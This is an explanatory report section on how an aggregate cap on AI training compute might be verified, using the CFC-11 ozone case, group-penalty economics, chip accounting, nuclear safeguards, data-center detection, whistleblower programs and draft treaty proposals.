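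The Secretariat depends mostly on states to report their own production, and states can correct their figures. Mozambique first reported consuming 81% more hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs, a group of refrigerants) in 2024 than its limit allowed, then corrected the figure to 0.5% under the limit. Eritrea's figure went from 17 tons of CO₂-equivalent over its limit to 4 tons under. These corrections may well be honest, but nobody can tell whether they are from the forms alone.

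### From concentration to emissions

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. Reported production peaked at about 350,000 tons a year in the 1980s and has been under 500 tons a year since 2010, according to a factsheet by NOAA (2018), the US agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly as the gas left in the foam ran out.

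Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found instead that emissions had risen (*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*). The concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

A simple calculation turns these concentrations into emissions. Sunlight high in the atmosphere slowly destroys CFC-11, and an average molecule lasts for a lifetime τ of about 57.5 years in their models. If the concentration is c, the air loses c/τ each year. Emissions must have replaced any part of that loss that doesn't appear as a fall in concentration:

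$$E = m\left(\frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta t}\right)$$

Here m is the weight of one part per trillion of CFC-11 across the whole atmosphere, about 24,000 tons. The average concentration was about 247 parts per trillion in the first period and 230 in the second, so emissions in tons a year were roughly

$$24{,}000 \times \left(\frac{247}{57.5} - 2.1\right) \approx 53{,}000$$

$$24{,}000 \times \left(\frac{230}{57.5} - 1.0\right) = 72{,}000$$

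Montzka and colleagues used a more detailed model that treats the two hemispheres and the upper atmosphere separately. They estimated CFC-11 emissions of 54,000 tons a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tons a year, or about 25%.

The lifetime of CFC-11 is a large source of error because it could be anywhere from 43 to 67 years. In the simple calculation, that range puts emissions in the first period between 38,000 and 87,000 tons a year. But the estimated increase between the periods varies only from 17,000 to 20,000 tons a year, because a wrong lifetime shifts both estimates in the same direction. An outside measurement of this kind is therefore much better at detecting a change than at checking an absolute limit, such as an aggregate cap on compute.

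Changes in the winds could also have slowed the fall in concentration. Simulations of the atmosphere suggested that the model might overstate the increase in emissions by as much as half, but the winds could not account for all of it. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to new emissions in the north. After 2012, polluted air reaching Hawaii from eastern Asia also began to carry extra CFC-11 along with other industrial gases. Old foam was an unlikely source, because its leak rate would have had to roughly double. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

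### Tracing the source

Scientists could not tell from the global total where the extra CFC-11 was coming from. "The atmosphere is very diffusive," Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol told the magazine *Eos*, so a signal fades with distance from its source. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan, which are close enough to detect individual plumes. They combined the readings with models that trace the air backward and found about 7,000 extra tons a year from eastern China, mainly from in or around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

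The treaty's scientific panel estimated that this was 60 ± 40% of the global increase (*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). The best estimate leaves 40% of the increase without a known source, but given the error, the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to about 80%. Few regions have stations close enough to measure their emissions this way, so the unexplained emissions may have come from places that nobody monitors.

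Emissions began rising in 2013, and scientists published the discovery in May 2018. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon exposed widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers (EIA, 2021). In Quito that November, the parties promised to share all their data on illegal production and use (Battesti, 2018). They also commissioned the scientific panel's report. China inspected factories and announced stricter enforcement, but its inspectors found far less CFC-11 than the air measurements implied.

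In 2019, global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tons, back to about their level before 2013. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the fall. The timing suggests that publicity and enforcement worked, even without a penalty based on the measured total. Chipperfield and colleagues expect the episode to delay the global recovery of the ozone layer by only 0.4 to 1.3 years. Under a quarterly cap on compute, however, a five-year delay in detection would allow 20 periods of cheating.

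The size of the violation is still uncertain. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate the excess emissions through 2019 at 120,000 to 440,000 tons. The treaty limits production, but air measurements detect only the CFC-11 that has escaped. Much of the illegal CFC-11 probably went into new foam, which may leak it for decades.

Exemptions cause a similar mismatch. States reported making about 179,000 tons of CFCs in 2024, nearly all of it as feedstock, which doesn't count toward the limits. The treaty's negotiators assumed only about 0.5% of feedstock would escape, or about 900 tons at 2024 levels. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that industrial emissions are still a problem. If a compute cap exempted safety research, an outside measurement would also include the exempt chip-hours, and the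 verifier would need another way to subtract them.

Measuring a discrepancy also doesn't guarantee that it will be resolved quickly. EIA's *Chemical Nightmare* cites an estimate that 17,200 ± 800 tons of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, were emitted in 2019, when states' reports implied 2,200. According to IISD, an institute that follows environmental negotiations, the parties' discussions of this gap were among the most heated at one of their meetings. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) notes that discrepancies between reported and measured HFCs were still contentious that month.

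Someone also has to keep paying for the measurements. Several regions have no monitoring stations, according to the environmental group NRDC, and the parties set aside $400,000 to evaluate sites for new ones. But in September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the existing network was shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

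### Charging every lab for the total

Suppose a verifier could measure the five labs' combined chip-hours from outside but could not see how much each lab used. In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a way to enforce a limit in this situation. She was thinking of farms whose fertilizer runs into the same river, where a regulator can test the water but can't tell whose fertilizer is in it. Her scheme charges each party for the whole excess, instead of dividing the bill among them. In its simplest form, if X is the measured total, C the cap and t a price, every party pays

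$$P = t\,(X - C)$$

When the total is under the cap, P is negative and every party receives a refund.

Take the earlier example in which Lab E raises its use from 8 million to 17 million chip-hours, bringing the total from 95 million to 104 million. If t is $1 per chip-hour, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Lab E pays at 95 million | Lab E pays at 104 million | Cost to Lab E of expanding |
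|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the charge for the excess equally | $0 | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Segerson's scheme without refunds | $0 | $4 million | $4 million |
| Segerson's scheme with refunds | −$5 million | $4 million | $9 million |

Suppose each extra chip-hour is worth 60 cents to Lab E. If the labs divide the charge, an extra chip-hour over the cap costs Lab E 20 cents, so it expands to 17 million chip-hours. With refunds, every extra chip-hour costs it a dollar, so it stays at 8 million. Without refunds, it expands until the total reaches 100 million, which happens when Lab E reaches 13 million.

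With refunds, a lab also doesn't have to guess what the others will do, because it does best to stop where one more chip-hour is worth exactly t, whatever they choose. Without refunds, Labs D and E might both try to use the same 5 million chip-hours left under the cap and push the total to 105 million. But if the total were 95 million, the refunds would cost the regulator $25 million. A fixed fee of $5 million per lab would recover that money without changing anyone's incentives. The regulator must still find the right t, because if it sets the price too low, the labs will pay it and exceed the cap.

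The obvious objection is that labs would pay for what other labs do. Labs A to D would each owe $4 million because Lab E expanded, even though none of them used more than before. The problem gets worse as the number of parties grows. At $1 a kilogram, the 13,000 extra tons of CFC-11 would have cost every party to the ozone treaty $13 million a year. The Comoros would have owed as much as China, and few governments would sign a treaty on those terms. The European arms treaty avoided this problem by giving each state its own limit.

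If the labs are rivals, the scheme could even reward overuse. Each extra million chip-hours that Lab A uses costs it $1 million but costs its four competitors a total of $4 million. A rich lab might consider that worthwhile, particularly if a smaller competitor could go bankrupt.

Labs could also collude. If all five agreed to cut their use, each chip-hour they gave up would earn them $5 in refunds, so they would probably cut far below the cap. That would satisfy someone who wants less AI computing, but the regulator would be paying a cartel to restrict its output. Without refunds, the labs would have no reason to go below the cap.

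Finally, the measurement is noisy. Suppose its typical error is 5 million chip-hours, about the same relative error as in the CFC-11 estimates, ignoring uncertainty about the gas's lifetime. Labs that used 95 million would then appear to exceed the cap about 16% of the time, and labs that used 104 million would appear to comply about 21% of the time. With refunds, the errors average out, though each lab's bill would typically be off by $5 million. Without refunds, the labs that used 95 million would each pay an average of about $0.4 million a quarter for violations that never happened. If the errors were independent, the verifier could reduce them by averaging over time, but it would need seven quarters to detect an excess of 4 million at two standard errors. Averaging would not remove a persistent error, such as a wrong lifetime for CFC-11.

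Laboratory experiments give mixed support to the theory. Participants play companies that earn more when they pollute more, and a computer charges them according to the group's total. John Spraggon found in 2002 that a charge with refunds brought groups close to the target total, though individuals' choices varied widely, which made the result less efficient. Fining everyone a fixed amount whenever the group missed the target worked less well. In 2004, a team that included Segerson let participants talk to one another first. Under a charge with refunds, the participants agreed to pollute far less than the target, as the theory of collusion predicts.

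In a 2005 experiment by Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas, the polluters also suffered from the pollution, much as AI labs would suffer from a catastrophe they caused. The version without refunds worked well, but the one with refunds had unpredictable effects and left participants worse off than no regulation. This suggests leaving out the refunds, though the participants played for small sums and weren't trying to drive one another out of business.

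A measured total is probably more useful for starting an investigation than for setting a fine. If it exceeded the labs' declared total by more than, say, twice the measurement's typical error, auditors could open every lab's records. Honest labs would lose some privacy but no money, and a lab would gain much less by inflating the total to hurt its competitors. The CFC-11 case followed roughly this pattern, with investigators looking for the source after the measurement.

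### What could replace the atmosphere?

CFC-11 is unusually easy to measure from outside. It mixes between the hemispheres in about a year, so a few remote stations can represent the whole world, and a state can't keep its emissions out of the sample. Any country can take measurements without another's permission. The gas also lasts for decades, so scientists who miss a violation one year can still find it the next.

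Unlike CFC-11, a chip-hour leaves no lasting trace in the atmosphere. The electricity turns into heat, which soon disperses, and the result may be a file that never leaves the building. Outsiders can test the models that labs release, but better algorithms can improve a model as much as more computing can, so its abilities are a poor guide to how many chip-hours went into it. These tests would also miss any model kept secret.

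The ozone treaty also covers nearly every country, while the five largest AI developers use well under half of the world's AI chips. Suppose the world used 240 million chip-hours and a verifier could measure that total to within 5%, or 12 million. Even if the verifier knew exactly how much everyone outside the agreement used, its estimate for the five labs would be uncertain by 12 million, more than twice their headroom. An outside measurement would work much better for a cap that covered nearly all large users of AI chips.

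The most promising substitutes for atmospheric measurements are the number of chips factories produce and the electricity data centers draw, which the next section examines. Both are harder to hide than a log file, though chips can sit idle and data centers can run other machines.

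## Counting AI chips and looking for hidden data centers

Every AI chip that leaves a factory has to end up somewhere, so a verifier can draw up a balance:

$$\text{made} - \text{retired} - \text{declared} = \text{unaccounted for}$$

If the result is well above zero, someone may be running a hidden data center. The missing chips could also be sitting in a warehouse, or the production figure could be wrong.

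Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because only a few companies make the chips and a state could spread a training run across many small sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also base their plans on chips, because states can control physical objects more easily than data or algorithms.

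### How small a hidden stock could a balance find?

Epoch AI put the world's AI chips at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A later summary of Epoch AI's work by clawdbytes (2026) gives roughly 20 million. Suppose factories have made 21 million in all, owners have retired 0.5 million, and the parties declare 20 million. That leaves 0.5 million unaccounted for. If the production figure has a standard error of 5%, or about 1 million, the verifier can't tell this gap from zero.

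A verifier who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm can have a 95% chance of detecting a hidden stock of chips only if the stock is at least 3.3 times the standard error of the balance. For comparison, the five largest developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that were 95% of a cap, they could add about 320,000 before reaching it. And 32,000 H100s, running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, can perform about 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a very capable model.

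| Error in the production figure | Smallest stock the verifier could reliably find | Could it find 320,000 chips? | Could it find 32,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 million | No | No |
| 1% | 690,000 | No | No |
| 0.1% | 69,000 | Yes | No |
| 0.01% | 6,900 | Yes | Yes |

The table ignores errors in the other two figures. Even without those errors, a verifier who relies on financial reports and analysts' guesses has little chance of finding a secret project. The balance is useful only if someone counts the chips at the factory.

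### Plutonium, chemicals and serial numbers

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar balance for decades:

$$\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock} = \text{material unaccounted for}$$

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel may handle 8,000 kilograms a year. If the measurements have an error of 1%, or 80 kilograms, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect is about 260 kilograms, enough for about 33 bombs. So inspectors also seal containers and install cameras in the plant.

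AI chips are more like sealed nuclear fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count and check by serial number, than like plutonium dissolved in acid, which is hard to measure. If inspectors watched every factory, they could count new chips almost exactly, and most of the error would come from chips made before the agreement. Those older chips might matter less over time. A headline in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, today's chips would make up 38% of the world's capacity in a year and 15% in two. But the hidden chips would still exist, and a treaty that slowed chip production would keep old chips important for longer.

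A cheating state can also make a balance add up by lying about the other two figures. It could report working chips as scrap, so inspectors should watch owners destroy any chips they scrap. Or it could let inspectors count its declared chips at Site 1, then truck them to Site 2 before inspectors count the chips there. The IAEA guards against this kind of borrowing by inspecting several sites at the same time. Recording serial numbers would also help.

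Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to keep track of chips once someone has found them. Inspectors could count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. States could start doing this immediately. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is. A server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. The chip can delay its reply to seem farther away but can't seem closer than it is, so several servers can narrow down its location. Like other attestations, this works only while the chip's signing key stays secret.

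National totals are much less reliable than counts of individual chips. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states report their imports and exports of certain chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. The exporter's figure often differs from the importer's, as also happens under the ozone treaty. Usually nobody has done anything wrong. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, or two countries may have different rules for mixtures and for goods that pass through a free port. Totals for AI chips would have similar mismatches. A factory in Taiwan may make a chip for an American company, which sends it to Mexico for assembly into a server and then sells it to a customer in Malaysia. If each country reports only totals, inspectors can't tell whether a mismatch of 10,000 chips comes from paperwork or from chips sent to a secret data center.

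### Factories, borders, satellites and power

The best place to count chips is near the start of the supply chain. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the fast memory that goes into them. The verifier can check the number of chips reported against the amount of memory delivered. Nvidia's B200, for example, uses eight stacks of memory. If memory makers deliver 8 million stacks for the B200 and Nvidia reports 950,000 finished chips, 400,000 stacks are missing. They may have been ruined during assembly, or Nvidia may have made 50,000 chips that it didn't report. The verifier would need to know the normal scrap rate to tell which.

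Outsiders without access to factories have to infer production from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies mainly on chip sellers' reported revenue. Sellers record revenue when they deliver chips to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running until weeks or months later. Its headline figures also leave out unsold chips. These gaps are large when production is growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is 2 million H100-equivalents, so a one-month delay at this supplier alone would shift the world total by about 670,000 H100-equivalents.

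A secret factory is a more serious problem, because its chips would be missing from both "made" and "declared" and the balance would still come out at zero. Epoch AI counts chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei but leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own designs, which are far fewer. Those omissions are harmless as long as everyone knows about them. A state could try to build a secret production line, but it would need specialized machines from a handful of suppliers, so a verifier should track those machines too.

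Customs records are a poor way to find smuggled chips, since smugglers lie on the forms. Epoch AI's total for China excludes smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A world balance can reveal smuggling even if no one is caught at the border, because the factory has already counted the chips, but it can't show which country has them.

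Satellite images can show large data centers under construction, along with their cooling equipment and power lines, and thermal images can show their waste heat. But Epoch AI's map of large sites still covers less than half of the world's estimated AI computing. A secret site could also be fairly small. Data centers use roughly twice as much power as their AI chips alone, so a site with 32,000 H100s at 700 watts each would need about 45 megawatts. A big aluminum smelter can use 1,000 megawatts, so a data center of that size next to it would add less than 5% to the heat and electricity use. Baker and colleagues note that a state could also build underground or underwater. But few companies know how to build underwater data centers, so the state might have to involve outsiders who could expose the project.

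Electricity use helps a verifier check the size of a known data center, but it is a poor way to find a hidden one. China uses over 1,100 gigawatts on average, and a 45-megawatt site would account for about 0.004% of that. For a known site, the verifier can estimate the number of chips by dividing the power they receive by the power each one needs. According to clawdbytes, OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity, from which Epoch AI inferred about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The main uncertainty is the type of chip. If a one-gigawatt site sends half its power to its chips, it can run about 710,000 H100-equivalents at 700 watts each, but newer chips might need only 480 watts per H100-equivalent, which would allow over a million.

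### Hundreds of possible witnesses

Large AI projects involve many people, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in companies' papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1 - 0.99^{287} \approx 94\%$$

A government could reduce this chance by choosing a small and loyal team. With 20 people who each had a 0.5% chance of talking, the chance that at least one of them talked would fall to about 10%. Teams may also shrink as AI takes over more of the research, although someone still has to build and maintain the data center.

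Employees can report an undeclared data center only if they know it wasn't declared. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest confidentially showing staff some of what their employer has declared. Verifiers would also meet employees regularly in person, so that a government couldn't easily silence them, and might pay rewards. Inspectors would interview employees and check whether their accounts contradict one another. Interviews require less courage than whistleblowing, but well-rehearsed employees could probably keep their stories consistent.

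### Six layers

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with those that earlier sections described. Their plan has six layers:

| Layer | What it can catch | How a party might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | False or missing records of a job | Break the chip's security, or plant a flaw during manufacture |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips that the declared jobs don't explain | Keep hidden work where no tap can see it |
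| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than the declared jobs need | Keep hidden work within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Anything that an employee knows and is willing to report | Use a small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Stories that don't match | Rehearse |
| National intelligence | Any violation, even without the party's cooperation | Counterintelligence |

The three layers that rely on equipment can't detect a hidden data center by themselves. Baker and colleagues would fill this gap by tracking chips from the factory to the scrapyard, or by building chips and servers that block forbidden work wherever they are.

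They argue that a sensible cheater will choose the kind of violation that the verifier is least likely to catch. Suppose a verifier has a 90% chance of catching false declarations, an 80% chance of catching undeclared work at known sites and a 30% chance of catching a hidden site. A cheater who knows this will build a hidden site, so the whole system is only about 30% effective. Better power meters would make no difference. A whistleblower program with a 50% chance of exposing hidden sites would raise the figure to

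$$1 - (1 - 0.3)(1 - 0.5) = 65\%$$

as long as the two methods fail independently. They may not. If 20 army officers run the site and never leave the base, the cheater avoids whistleblowers and interviews at the same time. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which seems more convincing for taps and spies than for the methods that depend on employees.

An aggregate cap is also vulnerable to small violations that add up. In the five-lab example, a lab that understated its declared jobs by 3 million chip-hours and used another 3 million at a hidden site would exceed the 5 million of headroom, even if each violation were too small to investigate. Baker and colleagues would allow for this by setting the threshold for each kind of violation at perhaps half of the overall limit. Their layers are meant to catch violations that involve thousands of chips for several months.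 About 2,300 chips running for three months would use up the 5 million, so the example is close to the smallest violation Baker and colleagues hope to catch.

### What outsiders got wrong about Claude

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has much more accurately than they can estimate how it uses them. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan revealed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that labs usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

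Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe two ways to estimate training compute. One is the chip-based calculation from the first section, and the other starts from the model itself. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of training text, so a model with N parameters and D tokens needs about

$$C = 6 \times N \times D$$

operations. (For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, N counts only those.) A company knows N and D, but an outsider has to guess both from prices and speed, and the errors multiply.

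A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), shows how much such a guess can change. The commenter Vladimir_Nesov had assumed that one generation of Claude Opus used 650 billion parameters at a time and 120 training tokens per parameter. After the disclosure, he lowered these figures to 450 billion and 60. The formula gives

$$6 \times (650 \times 10^9)^2 \times 120 \approx 3.0 \times 10^{26}$$

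$$6 \times (450 \times 10^9)^2 \times 60 \approx 7.3 \times 10^{25}$$

so the estimated number of operations fell by a factor of four. His estimate of the chips involved fell only by half, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because he now thinks that Anthropic used a more precise number format that runs at half the speed.

Developers rarely publish how many chips they can use, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the number from spending and power capacity. Anthropic's spending was fairly visible. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

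Even a perfect chip count wouldn't show how the chips were used. A lab with a million H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. It could spend them on one training run, on 30 runs of 10²⁶ operations, or on serving customers. In each case, the number of chips, the electricity bill and the building could look much the same from outside. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that states can observe one another's investments in computing and power but can't reliably learn what the computers are doing.

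Chip capacity does put an upper limit on use, which helps in verifying an aggregate cap. If the five labs' chips could supply only 99 million chip-hours in a quarter, the labs couldn't exceed a cap of 100 million, and the verifier wouldn't need to look at their work. In the running example, the chips could supply about 102 million, so the verifier would still have to check their idle time. The parties could avoid most of this checking by also capping the number of chips, just below the number needed to reach the limit on use.

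The disclosure also suggests that hidden projects are a bigger threat than many people thought. backslashN called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, including Plan A, which would make new algorithms public on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them is monitored. Another commenter concluded that a pause couldn't last as long as the plan's proponents had hoped. Vladimir_Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities require, which may be much more than a typical Claude model needed. All of them are guessing from one company's brief statement, but they are right that a smaller training run is easier to hide. Anthropic now recommends that regulators cover large developers' models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a run of that size would need only about 3,200 H100s for 90 days. That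 is a serious problem for a ban on dangerous training but a smaller one for an aggregate cap, because 3,200 chips are only 1% of the 320,000 that would break it.

### Chips abroad and on military bases

A country can also use chips that it neither owns nor hosts. Chinese labs have used overseas data centers to rent Nvidia chips that they couldn't legally import. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips.

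A chip balance can undercount the computing a country uses, even if no one hides any chips, because its labs can rent chips abroad. Suppose China declares a million chips at home, and its labs rent another 200,000 in Malaysia. Every chip is in its declared place and the balance comes out at zero, but Chinese labs are using 20% more computing than the count for China shows. Ownership records don't solve this, since the rented chips may belong to a Malaysian or American cloud company. An agreement would have to assign each chip-hour to the customer who used it and require cloud companies to declare their customers. Applications under the US rule could provide some of this information, but they go to the US government, which China is unlikely to accept as a neutral verifier.

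A lab could also rent chips through a shell company, or in a country that hasn't signed the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep large numbers of chips in cooperative countries. Epoch AI finds that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a few governments could already supervise most of it. If a customer cheats, Baker and colleagues would judge the cloud company or host country partly by whether it reported the violation. A host that fails to report a large, obvious violation is probably involved.

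Military sites are harder to check because states will refuse to let foreign inspectors look at the work. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that future treaties might have to cover them. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying limits on AI in weapons.

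Under a cap on total chip-hours, a state may not have to show what a military data center does. Inspectors could count the chips that go in and out, much as American inspectors stood at the gate of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk for years without touring the assembly line. The verifier would assume that every chip inside runs all the time. A base with 10,000 chips would use up 21.9 million chip-hours of the state's cap each quarter even if the chips sat idle, which gives the state a reason to keep ordinary work elsewhere. This method wouldn't satisfy parties who mainly fear what the army is building. The state would also still have to reveal where the chips are, although Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

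### Gathering the chips in one place

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would concentrate chips in fewer places. States would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites, where inspectors could monitor it. Inspectors would also monitor chip production to ensure that new chips go to those sites. The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about five years to reach that limit, so a small company or university could keep a few chips without being able to break the rule alone.

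Gathering chips into declared sites makes the balance much more informative. Today, 100,000 chips missing from the count could be spread among thousands of honest owners who never reported them. Once owning a large cluster outside a declared site is illegal, honest owners have a reason to come forward, and owners who don't are more likely to be hiding something. But a state that wanted 32,000 hidden chips could still scatter them among 2,000 groups of 16 and try to connect them over the internet. The draft's threshold alone wouldn't stop this, although training would be slow and awkward, and 2,000 sites would create many potential witnesses.

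The draft's inventory of chips would also supply the declared side of a chip balance. Five labs or five states could adopt the inventory first, because inspectors can count chips with clipboards and cameras years before chips have trustworthy built-in meters, and because chips that nobody declares in the first year will be the hardest to find later.
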